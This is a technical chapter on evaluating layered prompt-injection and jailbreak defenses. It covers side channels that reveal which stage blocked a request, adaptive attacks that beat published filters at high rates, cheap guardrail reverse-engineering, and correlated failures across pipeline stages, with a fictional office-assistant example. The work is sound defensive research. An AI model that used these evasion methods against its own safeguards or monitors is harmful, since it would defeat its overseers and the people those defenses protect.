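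An attacker can have more access to some stages than to others. The company's input classifier may be an open model that anyone can download, while its language model runs on a supplier's servers. The specification should therefore state the attacker's access to each stage separately.

### How a refusal reveals its source

Attackers can often work out which stage blocked them through side channels, meaning information leaked by the system's behavior. A classifier typically triggers the same message every time, whereas a model varies the wording of its refusals. Response time is another clue, because a request that fails at an early stage gets an answer sooner.

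In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues used these signs to infer which stage had blocked a request on two commercial models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. An immediate block suggested the input classifier, and a written refusal suggested the model itself. If the reply broke off midway, or the system began blocking later messages, an output check had probably caught the reply.

The office assistant could leak in the same way. The rule layer might trigger a standard notice within a second, while the output classifier can reject a reply only after the model has written it. If a proposed refund goes to the reviewer, the e-mail may get no answer for hours.

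Errors can leak information too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) discusses how companies can deploy *CaMeL*, a defense that restricts what an agent's code may do with untrusted data. If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, each run reveals whether the condition holds, which is one bit of information. Ten well-chosen runs could in principle single out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. The proposed remedy is to return successes and errors in the same format and with the same timing.

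McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the guarded model also write the classifiers' refusals, and running every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it. The company would then pay to process e-mails it has already decided to reject. To check whether these measures hide which stage blocked an e-mail, it can send e-mails that it knows will fail at particular stages, then ask someone who sees only the replies and their timing to guess the stage for each one.

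### Secret keys and secret designs

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, advises keeping even replaceable secrets to a minimum. The password to the company's refund account is an acceptable secret because staff can change it in a minute and lose nothing. The company shouldn't rely on keeping the arrangement of the filters secret, because after a leak it would have to redesign the pipeline to restore secrecy. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, is a poor place for either kind of secret because most LLMs leak secrets kept there (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026).

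Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection that depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One of them, Data Sentinel, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text, because it has evidently kept the model from following its instructions. The key is easy to replace, but the attack worked without it. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed the check and still redirected the model to the attacker's task. The model's accuracy was over 80% on both tasks they tried, about what they would expect with no defense.

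The other defense, MELON, runs an agent twice. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes any of the same actions in both runs, something in the material probably caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that triggered the malicious action only in the normal run. Giving the search MELON's paper and code raised the success rate to 95%.

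Secrecy therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, and that benefit would have ended as soon as the attacker read a published paper. A company that ran only the uninformed attack would think MELON stops about one attack in four, when it stops one in twenty against an informed attacker. These figures come from one search method and one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and secrecy could matter more or less for another defense. But most of the attacks succeeded without inside knowledge, so keeping the design secret would not have made MELON effective.

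### Whether to hide the blocking stage

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to reveal which stage blocked a request. Their staged attack on one pipeline succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attacker could see the blocking stage, while a version developed on a stand-in pipeline succeeded on 33%. The gap is only a rough guide to how much hiding the blocking stage helps, because the two attacks differed in other ways. The second attack also had some help, because the researchers saved time by choosing its best candidates with tests on the target's individual stages, which an attacker who sees only the final result could not run.

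This advice is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker can know a pipeline's whole design and still not see which stage rejected a particular e-mail. The company can hide that information as an extra obstacle, as long as it doesn't rely on the obstacle when it claims the pipeline is secure.

Hiding which stage blocked an attempt delays attackers most when further attempts are expensive or likely to get them banned. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that secrecy works best against a first attack, and far less well when attackers can probe a defense repeatedly and learn from each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues report that their exploratory queries would have got their account banned if Anthropic had not approved the work. Against GPT-5, however, they found that gaps in the identity checks let them start new conversations with no link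 to the old ones. An attacker can e-mail the office assistant from a new address at almost no cost, so hiding the stage is a weak protection there unless the attack also requires a real order.

Secrecy delays attackers even less when they can practise on their own copy of a component. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used only an agent's responses to identify which open guard classifier it was using, with perfect accuracy in several settings. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can download it and study it with white-box access.

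Withholding from the company's own testers which stage blocked an attempt doesn't make the pipeline any stronger, and a low success rate may then mean only that the testers lacked that information. The main test should tell them which stage blocked each attempt, and a second test can show them only what a customer would see. The difference between the two success rates is an estimate of how much hiding this information protects against that particular attack. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommend giving human testers the details of every defense in the system.

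A less informed attacker can still be useful for finding failures. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defenses with publicly circulating prompts and explicitly assumed that the attacker did not know which defense was in place, so any defense that fails even this test has a serious problem.

### Budgets, harm and false refusals

The attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, so the budget should fix that number, along with computing power and hours of human work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* avoids some of this problem by giving every technique in a category the same number of queries to the target, on the grounds that real attackers pay for queries and risk being detected. It also excludes techniques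 that require changing the model's system prompt, which an ordinary user can't do.

Evaluators should count the attempts they make while developing an attack as well as those in the final run. McKenzie and colleagues put the computing cost of their main attack at about $1,000, but this excludes what they call a considerable cost of trying other settings, which an attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay.

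The definition of success should be as concrete as the system allows. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* counts an attack as successful only if the exact secret appears in the model's response. This rule avoids judgments about partial leaks, but a secret that the model translates or spells backwards would not count. Harmful advice is harder to score. McKenzie and colleagues classified a response as maximally harmful if their grader did not consider it a refusal and gave it five out of five for both specificity and persuasiveness.

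An evaluation needs a fixed version of its grader and a backup grader. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A backup model from another developer graded all 240 and judged 167 to be successful attacks. If the study had counted refusals as failed attacks, it would have missed all 167, and the pipelines would have looked stronger than they were. Graders can also be fooled in the same ways as the filters being tested, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

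Finally, the company should set the highest false refusal rate it will accept and fix the thresholds before the attacks begin. Otherwise it can respond to a bad result by tightening the filters until they stop the attacks but also block much of its ordinary mail. McKenzie and colleagues set their thresholds using 4,000 harmless queries. They chose from the pairs of input and output thresholds that kept the combined refusal rate below their limit. The company's limit should also apply to the whole pipeline.

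### The objection that such attackers are unrealistic

Few people who write to a small company have its source code or a cluster of processors. The company could reasonably object that testing against an attacker with full knowledge and a large computing budget reveals little about its real risks, and might lead it to abandon filters that stop nearly every attack it will receive.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works at all. They accept defenses that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking them takes more computing than anyone has. But they don't think a defense offers that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

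The budgets are also smaller than the objection suggests. A small group could afford the $1,000 attack. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, spent less than $85 on ordinary queries to train a close imitation of the safeguards on commercial chatbots. So an attacker who starts with no inside knowledge can acquire a good deal of it cheaply. One attacker's spending can also benefit others, since someone who finds a working attack can share it with people who could never have developed it.

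The objection holds for forecasts of losses, and Carlini and colleagues agree that an evaluation's purpose should shape its method. The company can run a separate test with a weaker attacker and label the result accordingly, but it should not present that result as evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### The specification for the office assistant

The company's completed specification might look like this. The figures are invented, and a business with more at stake would choose larger ones.

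| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Stages, in order | Rule layer, input classifier, language model, output classifier, permission check, human reviewer |
| Settings | Input threshold s = 0.40 and output threshold t = 0.30; copies of all rules, prompts and permission code |
| Versions | Dated versions of every model; a log of the model that answered each call; separate results if a version changes |
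| Escalation | Refunds above $200 go to the reviewer, who works through them alongside normal requests; the final outcome counts |
| Attacker's knowledge | The full design, including rules, thresholds and code, but no passwords or customer records |
| Attacker's access | White-box copies of the rules and both classifiers; black-box access to the language model; the blocking stage visible in the main test and hidden in a second one |
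| Attacker's actions | May send e-mail from any outside address and place real orders; may not change the system prompt or log in as staff |
| Budget | 500 e-mails to the pipeline per goal, including those used in development; $2,000 of computing; 20 working days by specialists |
| Goals | 20 refunds that the company does not owe and 20 disclosures of another customer's data |
| Success | The test account pays out a refund that the written refund policy does not allow, or an outgoing message reveals a fact from another (fictitious) customer's record |
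| Grading | A script checks payments and searches messages for the planted facts; two employees read the remaining messages for paraphrased leaks |
| False refusals | At most 40 of 2,000 legitimate e-mails (2%) for the whole pipeline |

The attack success rate depends heavily on how the success criterion is worded. If the company defined success as money going to the wrong person, a sound permission check would hold the attack success rate for refunds at zero. But a customer who has received the goods and wants to keep them could still persuade the assistant to return the money. The permission check would allow that refund because it goes to the right person for the right amount, and the company would lose the money. The criterion in the table counts this as a successful attack.

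## What fixed attack sets measure and what they miss

The 1,000 attack e-mails behind the company's 0.3% estimate are a fixed attack set, because they were written before the test and every version of the office assistant would face the same ones. A fixed attack set published with tasks and scoring rules is a static benchmark. Designers of defenses against prompt injection usually report their results on one.

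### How AgentDojo builds and scores a test

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is among the most popular of these benchmarks. It gives an agent simulated accounts and tools in four suites: banking, travel, an office workspace and the chat service Slack. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying the bill in a certain file. Its injection tasks are possible attacker goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. While the agent works on the user task, it reads material that contains planted instructions to carry out the injection task.

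AgentDojo's banking suite pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark built on AgentDojo, uses three of the four suites, with 389 cases in all. AgentDojo creates the planted text by inserting each attack goal into a hand-written template. AgentDojo has several templates, but many studies report results for only one, and that template's wording is the same whatever the defense.

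Scoring is mostly automatic. When the agent stops, a program written for each task checks whether the attacker's task happened and whether the user's task did. The attack success rate is the share of cases where the attacker's task happened, and utility under attack is the share where the agent still completed the user's task. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted an attack. It can be low because a defense blocks legitimate work or because the model can't do the task, so it needs to be compared with the clean utility of the undefended model.

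This is a good design in many ways. It tests the agent in action and has a concrete success criterion. Its weakness is the planted text.

### Why the score flatters a defense

The attack template is older than most of the defenses it tests, so their designers could read it while building them. Nobody rewrites the template when it fails, but a real attacker can read the defense, or at least probe it, before writing the attack.

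Some defenses have also been trained on attacks much like those in the test. Filters such as PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, are trained on harmless texts and known attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested PromptGuard against several fixed templates on an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With the filter, two templates never succeeded, and two others succeeded in 20.0% and 31.2% of cases, compared with 27.4% and 41.9% without it. All four were public, so a designer could have reported a perfect score or a poor one depending on which template they chose.

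He and colleagues also found that training on fixed attacks made a model only slightly more resistant to injections. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks only and another on attacks that a second model kept inventing during a separate search. Against five families of fixed attacks that neither version had seen, the first version failed in 26.0% of cases, the second in 4.19%, and the untrained model in 33.3%. Against an adaptive search, the failure rates were 50.0%, 17.5% and 57.5%, respectively.

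A third problem, which has grown as models have improved, is that some models resist the fixed attacks without any defense. When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 undefended, AgentDojo's usual template succeeded in only one of 389 cases (0.3%). Any filter placed in front of that model will get an excellent score, even one that does nothing. Nasr and colleagues found the same with GPT-5 Mini, against which the template never succeeded. But their adaptive attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases, while the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* raised Haiku's rate only to 1.8%. The static scores of 0% and 0.3% don't reveal this gap, although the two models may be closer than it suggests because the adaptive attacks differed.

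If a test measures only attack success, a defense can also score well by breaking the agent. Ma and colleagues tested a filter called ProtectAI on AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks. The filter reduced the template's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 51.1% to 8.2%, but it also reduced the number of user tasks the agent could complete from 28 of 60 to one. An agent that can do almost nothing gives an attacker little to hijack, though newly written attacks still succeeded 19.1% of the time here.

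### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

The most thorough comparison of static and adaptive results is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which covers twelve defenses in four families. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to the model's input. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimized against earlier jailbreaks. Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filtering defenses are guard classifiers, and the secret-knowledge defenses are Data Sentinel and MELON from the previous section.

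For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the planted text up to 800 times per case, using the results of earlier attempts. In the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained an attacker model on its own successes and failures. They also used gradients against RPO and held a public competition with more than 500 entrants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The AgentDojo figures are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. AgentDojo's template does not apply to the four defenses marked with a dash, because the researchers tested them on other benchmarks.

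| Family | Defense | Adaptive attack | Static success | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search, people | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Sandwiching | Search, people | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradients | – | 98%, 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
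| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search, people | 2% (designers), 5% (retest) | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search, people | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search, people | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search, people | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search, people | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | – | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
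| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search, people | 0% | 89% |

The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The study's headline figures for Spotlighting, about 1% under static attacks and over 95% under adaptive ones, show a larger gap than the table does. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, where the template succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it. Comparing those two rates was enough to show, from the static test alone, that Spotlighting gave that model almost no protection against the template.

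When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 attempts against undefended Gemini, 14 with Spotlighting, and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore slowed the attacker down, but it also reduced the agent's clean utility from 74% to 39%.

Static scores can miss a defense's strengths as well as its weaknesses. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defense, so its scores could not show whether the defenses helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that both defenses helped on that model.

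Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test where they could, so they warn that the rates in the table are not comparable across defenses. The attack on StruQ, for example, only had to make the model produce a certain phrase, while an attack on AgentDojo has to make an agent take a particular action. A defense that attackers beat in 71% of cases on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily stronger than one they beat in every case on another.

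The study is also weaker evidence about pipelines than its title suggests. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but nearly all the success rates they publish are for a single added defense. The closest thing to a pipeline is a filter in front of MetaSecAlign. With PIGuard as the filter, the search succeeded in 64% of cases, after a median of 93 attempts. With PIGuard in front of the ordinary Llama model from which MetaSecAlign was made, it succeeded in 61%, after a median of 45. Adding MetaSecAlign as a second layer about doubled the median number of attempts without lowering the success rate.

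None of the twelve defenses resembles the office assistant's permission check. Nasr and colleagues excluded designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against those designs. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

### Three comparisons from 2026

*AutoDojo* tests a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defense is in place and sees only how often each planted text succeeded. A language model reads this record, guesses what is blocking the attack and writes a new version, repeating the process six times for each goal. Each text has to work across several user requests, because an attacker who plants it in a hotel review can't know what the next reader's agent will be doing.

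Even this attacker succeeded more often than the static attacks against several defenses. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspicious instructions. The rate changed much less for defenses that restrict the agent's actions. It stayed at 0% against CaMeL, though adding CaMeL lowered the agent's clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%. Against Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call, it went from 8.2% to 7.7%.

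Some adaptive attack success rates in *AutoDojo* are lower than the static ones. With no defense on GPT-4o-mini, the static rate was 58.6% and the adaptive rate was 52.4%. This can happen because the search starts from existing attacks but has to return a new text, even if an old one worked better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to isolate what the rewriting adds. A real attacker would use the better text, so the higher of the two rates better reflects what an attacker could achieve.

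Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested eight defenses on 13 sets of text tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing reports. The planted texts tried to make the model insert a phishing link or an advertisement, deny the user access or report a false system failure. One static attack, "combined", joins several well-known tricks, and another, "direct", simply states the attacker's request. In the adaptive attack, a small language model rewrites the request in ten styles. If all of them fail, it makes the text subtler when the defense has blocked it and more forceful when the model has ignored it. The protected model was Qwen3-4B unless the defense came with its own model. These are averages over the 13 sets:

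| Defense | Clean utility (out of 100) | Combined | Direct | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22% | 27% | 79% |

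PISanitizer has the largest gap, and its designers had tested it against the combined attack. Attention Tracker has almost no gap, but it rejects so much ordinary text that few people could use it. Geng and colleagues also ran PromptGuard and PIGuard on two older static benchmarks, where both scored a perfect 0%.

The third comparison, by He and colleagues, found smaller gaps. For each of seven defenses, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model it rose by 11.5 points, so the gap averaged 15.8 points across the two models.

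The static and adaptive averages come from different sets of cases, which may explain some of the gap between them. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks, which took far more resources, ran on 40, and the researchers picked cases in which a simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would have separated the effect of case selection from the effect of attack type. Each of the 40 cases also accounts for 2.5 percentage points of an attack's result. PIGuard's average over the six adaptive attacks was 33.8%, slightly worse than the 32.1% for no defense, but that difference is less than one case per attack.

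### Why the gaps differ

PIGuard appears in all four studies, and its results vary enormously:

| Study | Protected model | What the attacker had | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 attempts per case; the filter's scores | 0% | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Six rounds per goal; a count of successes | 0% | 28% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Six rounds per goal; a count of successes | 0% | 0.8% |
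| Geng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Ten styles, then revisions; whether the filter blocked the text | 22–27% | 79% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Up to 200 attempts per case; a record of the agent's actions | 6% | 50% |

A text that gets past the filter must still work on the protected model, which limits how often attacks can succeed. Few attacks worked on Haiku with or without PIGuard, so Haiku's small gap is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

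The attacker's budget and information also affect the attack success rate, though less predictably. Doubling the rounds in *AutoDojo* raised the rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 28.0% to 30.8%. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the filter's scores and the reason for each failure, the rate fell to 23.4%, because the rewriting model focused on evading the filter and produced texts too mild to redirect the agent. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the drop reflects a failure of one search method, but it shows that a better-informed attack isn't automatically stronger.

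The choice of test cases may affect the attack success rate as much as the choice of attacker. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the *AutoDojo* attacks succeeded in 56.3% of banking cases and 8.6% of travel cases. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking suite, which they considered less realistic. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace suite because its long documents often kept their agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's. Two studies that report results on AgentDojo may therefore have only half of its suites in common.

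The attacker's goals also differ. In *PIArena*, a response with an unwanted advertisement can count as a success, which is easier to get than a bank transfer with the right account number. The direct attack, which uses no trickery, succeeded against undefended GPT-5 70% of the time on one of the question-answering sets. GPT-5 Mini's perfect record against AgentDojo's template is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5 models are secure in general.

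For the office assistant, the most important difference between tasks may be how much the user leaves unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks into three groups. Some requests state the action and all its details. Others state the action but leave details, such as the amount of a bill, to a document. A few leave the action itself to outside text, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded in 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of cases in the three groups, respectively. When the task requires the agent to follow instructions in outside text, an attack no longer has to look like a foreign instruction, so a filter has less to detect.

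Only 24 of the 389 cases are in the most open group, so they barely affect the overall rate of 28.0%. The group's 54.2% rate is a rough figure because its cases come from only four user tasks, and one of the three AgentDyn suites did not follow the pattern. Still, an assistant that reads and acts on customers' e-mails mostly handles cases like these. The company deploying it should expect a worse rate than the benchmark's average, and would have to write its own cases to measure the difference.

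### Benchmarks that generate their own attacks

A benchmark such as *AutoDojo* writes its attacks after the defense exists, which fixes the most obvious fault of a static set. *AutoDojo* argues that retraining a filter on its attacks won't make the benchmark stale, because it can run again and look for whatever the new filter misses. The paper doesn't test this. A retrained filter might instead learn patterns that recur across the generated attacks, since the rewriting model chooses from a few styles and the goals and simulated accounts stay the same from run to run.

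An experiment by He and colleagues shows how a defense can adapt to a particular attack generator. They used RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, to produce new training examples for Qwen3-4B. The attacker mostly converged on two formats that worked. Training on these examples reduced the average success rate of five unfamiliar families of static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different search method still succeeded 40.0% of the time. A benchmark that used only RL-Hammer would have missed much of this remaining vulnerability.

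A similar problem arose with image classifiers, where AutoAttack's standard set of attacks gave unusual defenses better scores than they deserved. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues ask designers not to treat their automated attacks as a target. Generating attacks is still valuable, but it only postpones the problem, and for how long depends on whether people keep adding new search methods and stronger rewriting models. *AutoDojo* also provides a library of finished attacks, and anyone who tests with that library alone is using a fixed set again.

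### What a fixed set is good for

Fixed sets take little effort to run and are repeatable, so they suit regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. If the company updates its input classifier and the number of old attack e-mails that get through rises from 3 to 40, it can find out the same afternoon that something has broken. After each adaptive test, the company can add the successful attack e-mails to the set, but it should keep some of them away from the people who tune the filters.

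A fixed set can also reveal stages that add little protection. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the template's success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 54.2% with PromptGuard and 58.6% without it. A filter that misses a public text from 2024 is unlikely to stop an attacker who is trying to get past it. This check works only if the attacks succeed against the undefended model, so it would have been useless on Haiku. Blocking a fixed attack also doesn't show that a filter will stop a determined attacker, since PIGuard stopped the template completely but let through many of the rewritten attacks.

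The third use is as a lower bound. Let s(c, a) be 1 if attack a succeeds in case c, and 0 if it fails. For an old attack a₀ and the set A of everything an attacker could send,

average over c of s(c, a₀) ≤ average over c of [ max over a in A of s(c, a) ]

The right-hand side is the success rate of an attacker who finds a working text wherever one exists. It can't be below the left-hand side, because that attacker could always send the old text, so a static rate of 30% is evidence of weakness. With several templates, the company can tighten the bound by counting a case as broken if any of them works.

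A static attack success rate of 0% gives no information about how often a better attacker would succeed, because the lower bound it sets is zero. PIGuard stopped the template in all 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini. A common rule of thumb turns zero failures in n independent trials into an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, here 0.8%. That limit accounts for chance in the choice of cases, but it assumes that the next attacker will use the same template. Rewritten attacks succeeded in 109 of the same 389 cases.

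## Why component tests and ablations misstate the strength of the whole

The company's estimate of 0.3% would be unreliable even if every attacker sent one of the same 1,000 e-mails. The company got it by multiplying three miss rates it had measured separately, which works only if the filters' misses are unrelated.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that every stage lets through. Take the rule layer and the input classifier, which miss 20% and 10% of the attack e-mails. Let M₁ be 1 when the rule layer misses an e-mail and 0 when it catches it, and let M₂ do the same for the classifier. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together:

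joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + cov(M₁, M₂)

The covariance is the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, times the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the company's two filters, p₁p₂ is 0.02 and the square root is √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.12. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0, and 2% of the e-mails pass both filters. If ρ is 0.5, the rate is 0.02 + 0.06 = 8%, or 80 e-mails instead of 20. The rate can't exceed 10%, because the classifier alone stops the other 90%. It can fall to zero if each filter catches everything the other misses.

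With the output classifier's 15% added, the three separate rates are compatible with anything from 0 to 100 of the 1,000 e-mails getting through. The company estimated three. Knowing the correlation between each pair of filters would narrow the range but would not determine the number. The company can measure it directly by sending the same e-mails through all the filters and counting how many get through. This gives the right answer for those e-mails, but not for the ones an attacker has yet to write.

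Two filters can have correlated misses without sharing any code or training data, because some e-mails are harder for both to catch. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attack e-mails are crude and 200 are subtle. The rule layer misses 5% of the crude ones and 80% of the subtle ones, or 20% overall. The classifier misses 2.5% and 40%, or 10% overall. If their misses are unrelated within each group, one crude e-mail and 64 subtle ones pass both filters. That is a joint rate of 6.5%, more than three times the 2% predicted by multiplying the overall rates.

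### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several people write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them should very rarely be wrong at once.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

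But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately, but programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They limit their conclusion to this one program, and say only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

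*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents, models and programming languages did not remove the overlap. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

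Both experiments used random inputs, so shared failures were rare in absolute terms. Knight and Leveson's 1,255 cases were about 0.13% of the million inputs tested, but an attacker who could choose the input would need only one of them.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The formula for the joint miss rate assumes that both filters see the same text. An adaptive attacker writes a different text for each defense, and testers who attack the stages one at a time do the same. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed distinguish three quantities that such tests can measure:

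| Quantity | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Goals vulnerable under separate attacks | Writes a new attack for each stage and counts the goals that succeed against every stage |
| Shared failures on one prompt | Gives every stage the same text and counts the texts that all of them miss |
| Success against the assembled pipeline | Attacks all the stages together and counts the goals achieved |

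The formula applies only to shared failures on one prompt. The company deploying the pipeline needs to know how often attacks succeed against the whole pipeline.

Suppose that for each of the 20 refund goals in the office assistant example, the attacker finds one e-mail that passes only the rule layer and another that passes only the input classifier. Each filter can then be bypassed on all 20 goals, but none of the 40 e-mails passes both. The company can't tell from these results whether a different e-mail would pass both filters, and there might be one for every goal or for none.

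If every stage only accepts or rejects, a text that passes the whole pipeline must also pass each stage alone, so attacking the stages separately gives, in principle, an upper limit on how often attacks on the whole pipeline can succeed. But real searches miss some attacks, so a stage tested alone can appear to block an attacker's goal that is still achieved against the full pipeline. Some stages also rewrite the prompt or change how the model answers, and later stages then receive inputs that the separate tests didn't cover.

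### Seven stages attacked together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a pipeline with seven added stages. Two are filters that look for statistically unusual text, and two are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The other three are a guard classifier, a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse, and a stage that runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The main model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, chosen for its weak safety training because overlap between defenses is measurable only if attacks sometimes succeed. They tested 100 harmful requests in three runs, using attacks that adapted to each defense.

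The guard classifier did nearly all the work. It reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself, and the full seven-stage pipeline reduced it to 2%. Those rates are too low to reveal much about the other stages, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the pipeline without the guard:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended model | 74% |
| Best single stage of the six | 64.7% |
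| Six stages, predicted from separate attacks | 47.3% |
| Six stages, attacked together | 57.3% |

The prediction counts a goal as achieved only if the separate attacks succeeded against all six stages. The predicted improvement over the best single stage was 17.4 percentage points, but the assembled pipeline improved on that stage by only 7.4. The company's method of multiplying the six separate success rates would have been much less accurate. It gives a success rate of about 14%, which is so low partly because every separate test includes the same model, so the product counts the model's own refusals six times.

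They also tested four pairs of stages, and none of the pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. The same was true of the six-stage pipeline on Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training. The success rate predicted from the separate attacks was 1.3%, but the assembled pipeline let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for its best single stage.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the stages, but chance in the search could explain much of it. If a single search fails by chance, the prediction counts the goal as blocked. Two searches against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of goals, with a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-rate formula, both would succeed on only about 67% of goals, even with no defense present. Whatever the cause, the prediction overstated the pipeline's strength.

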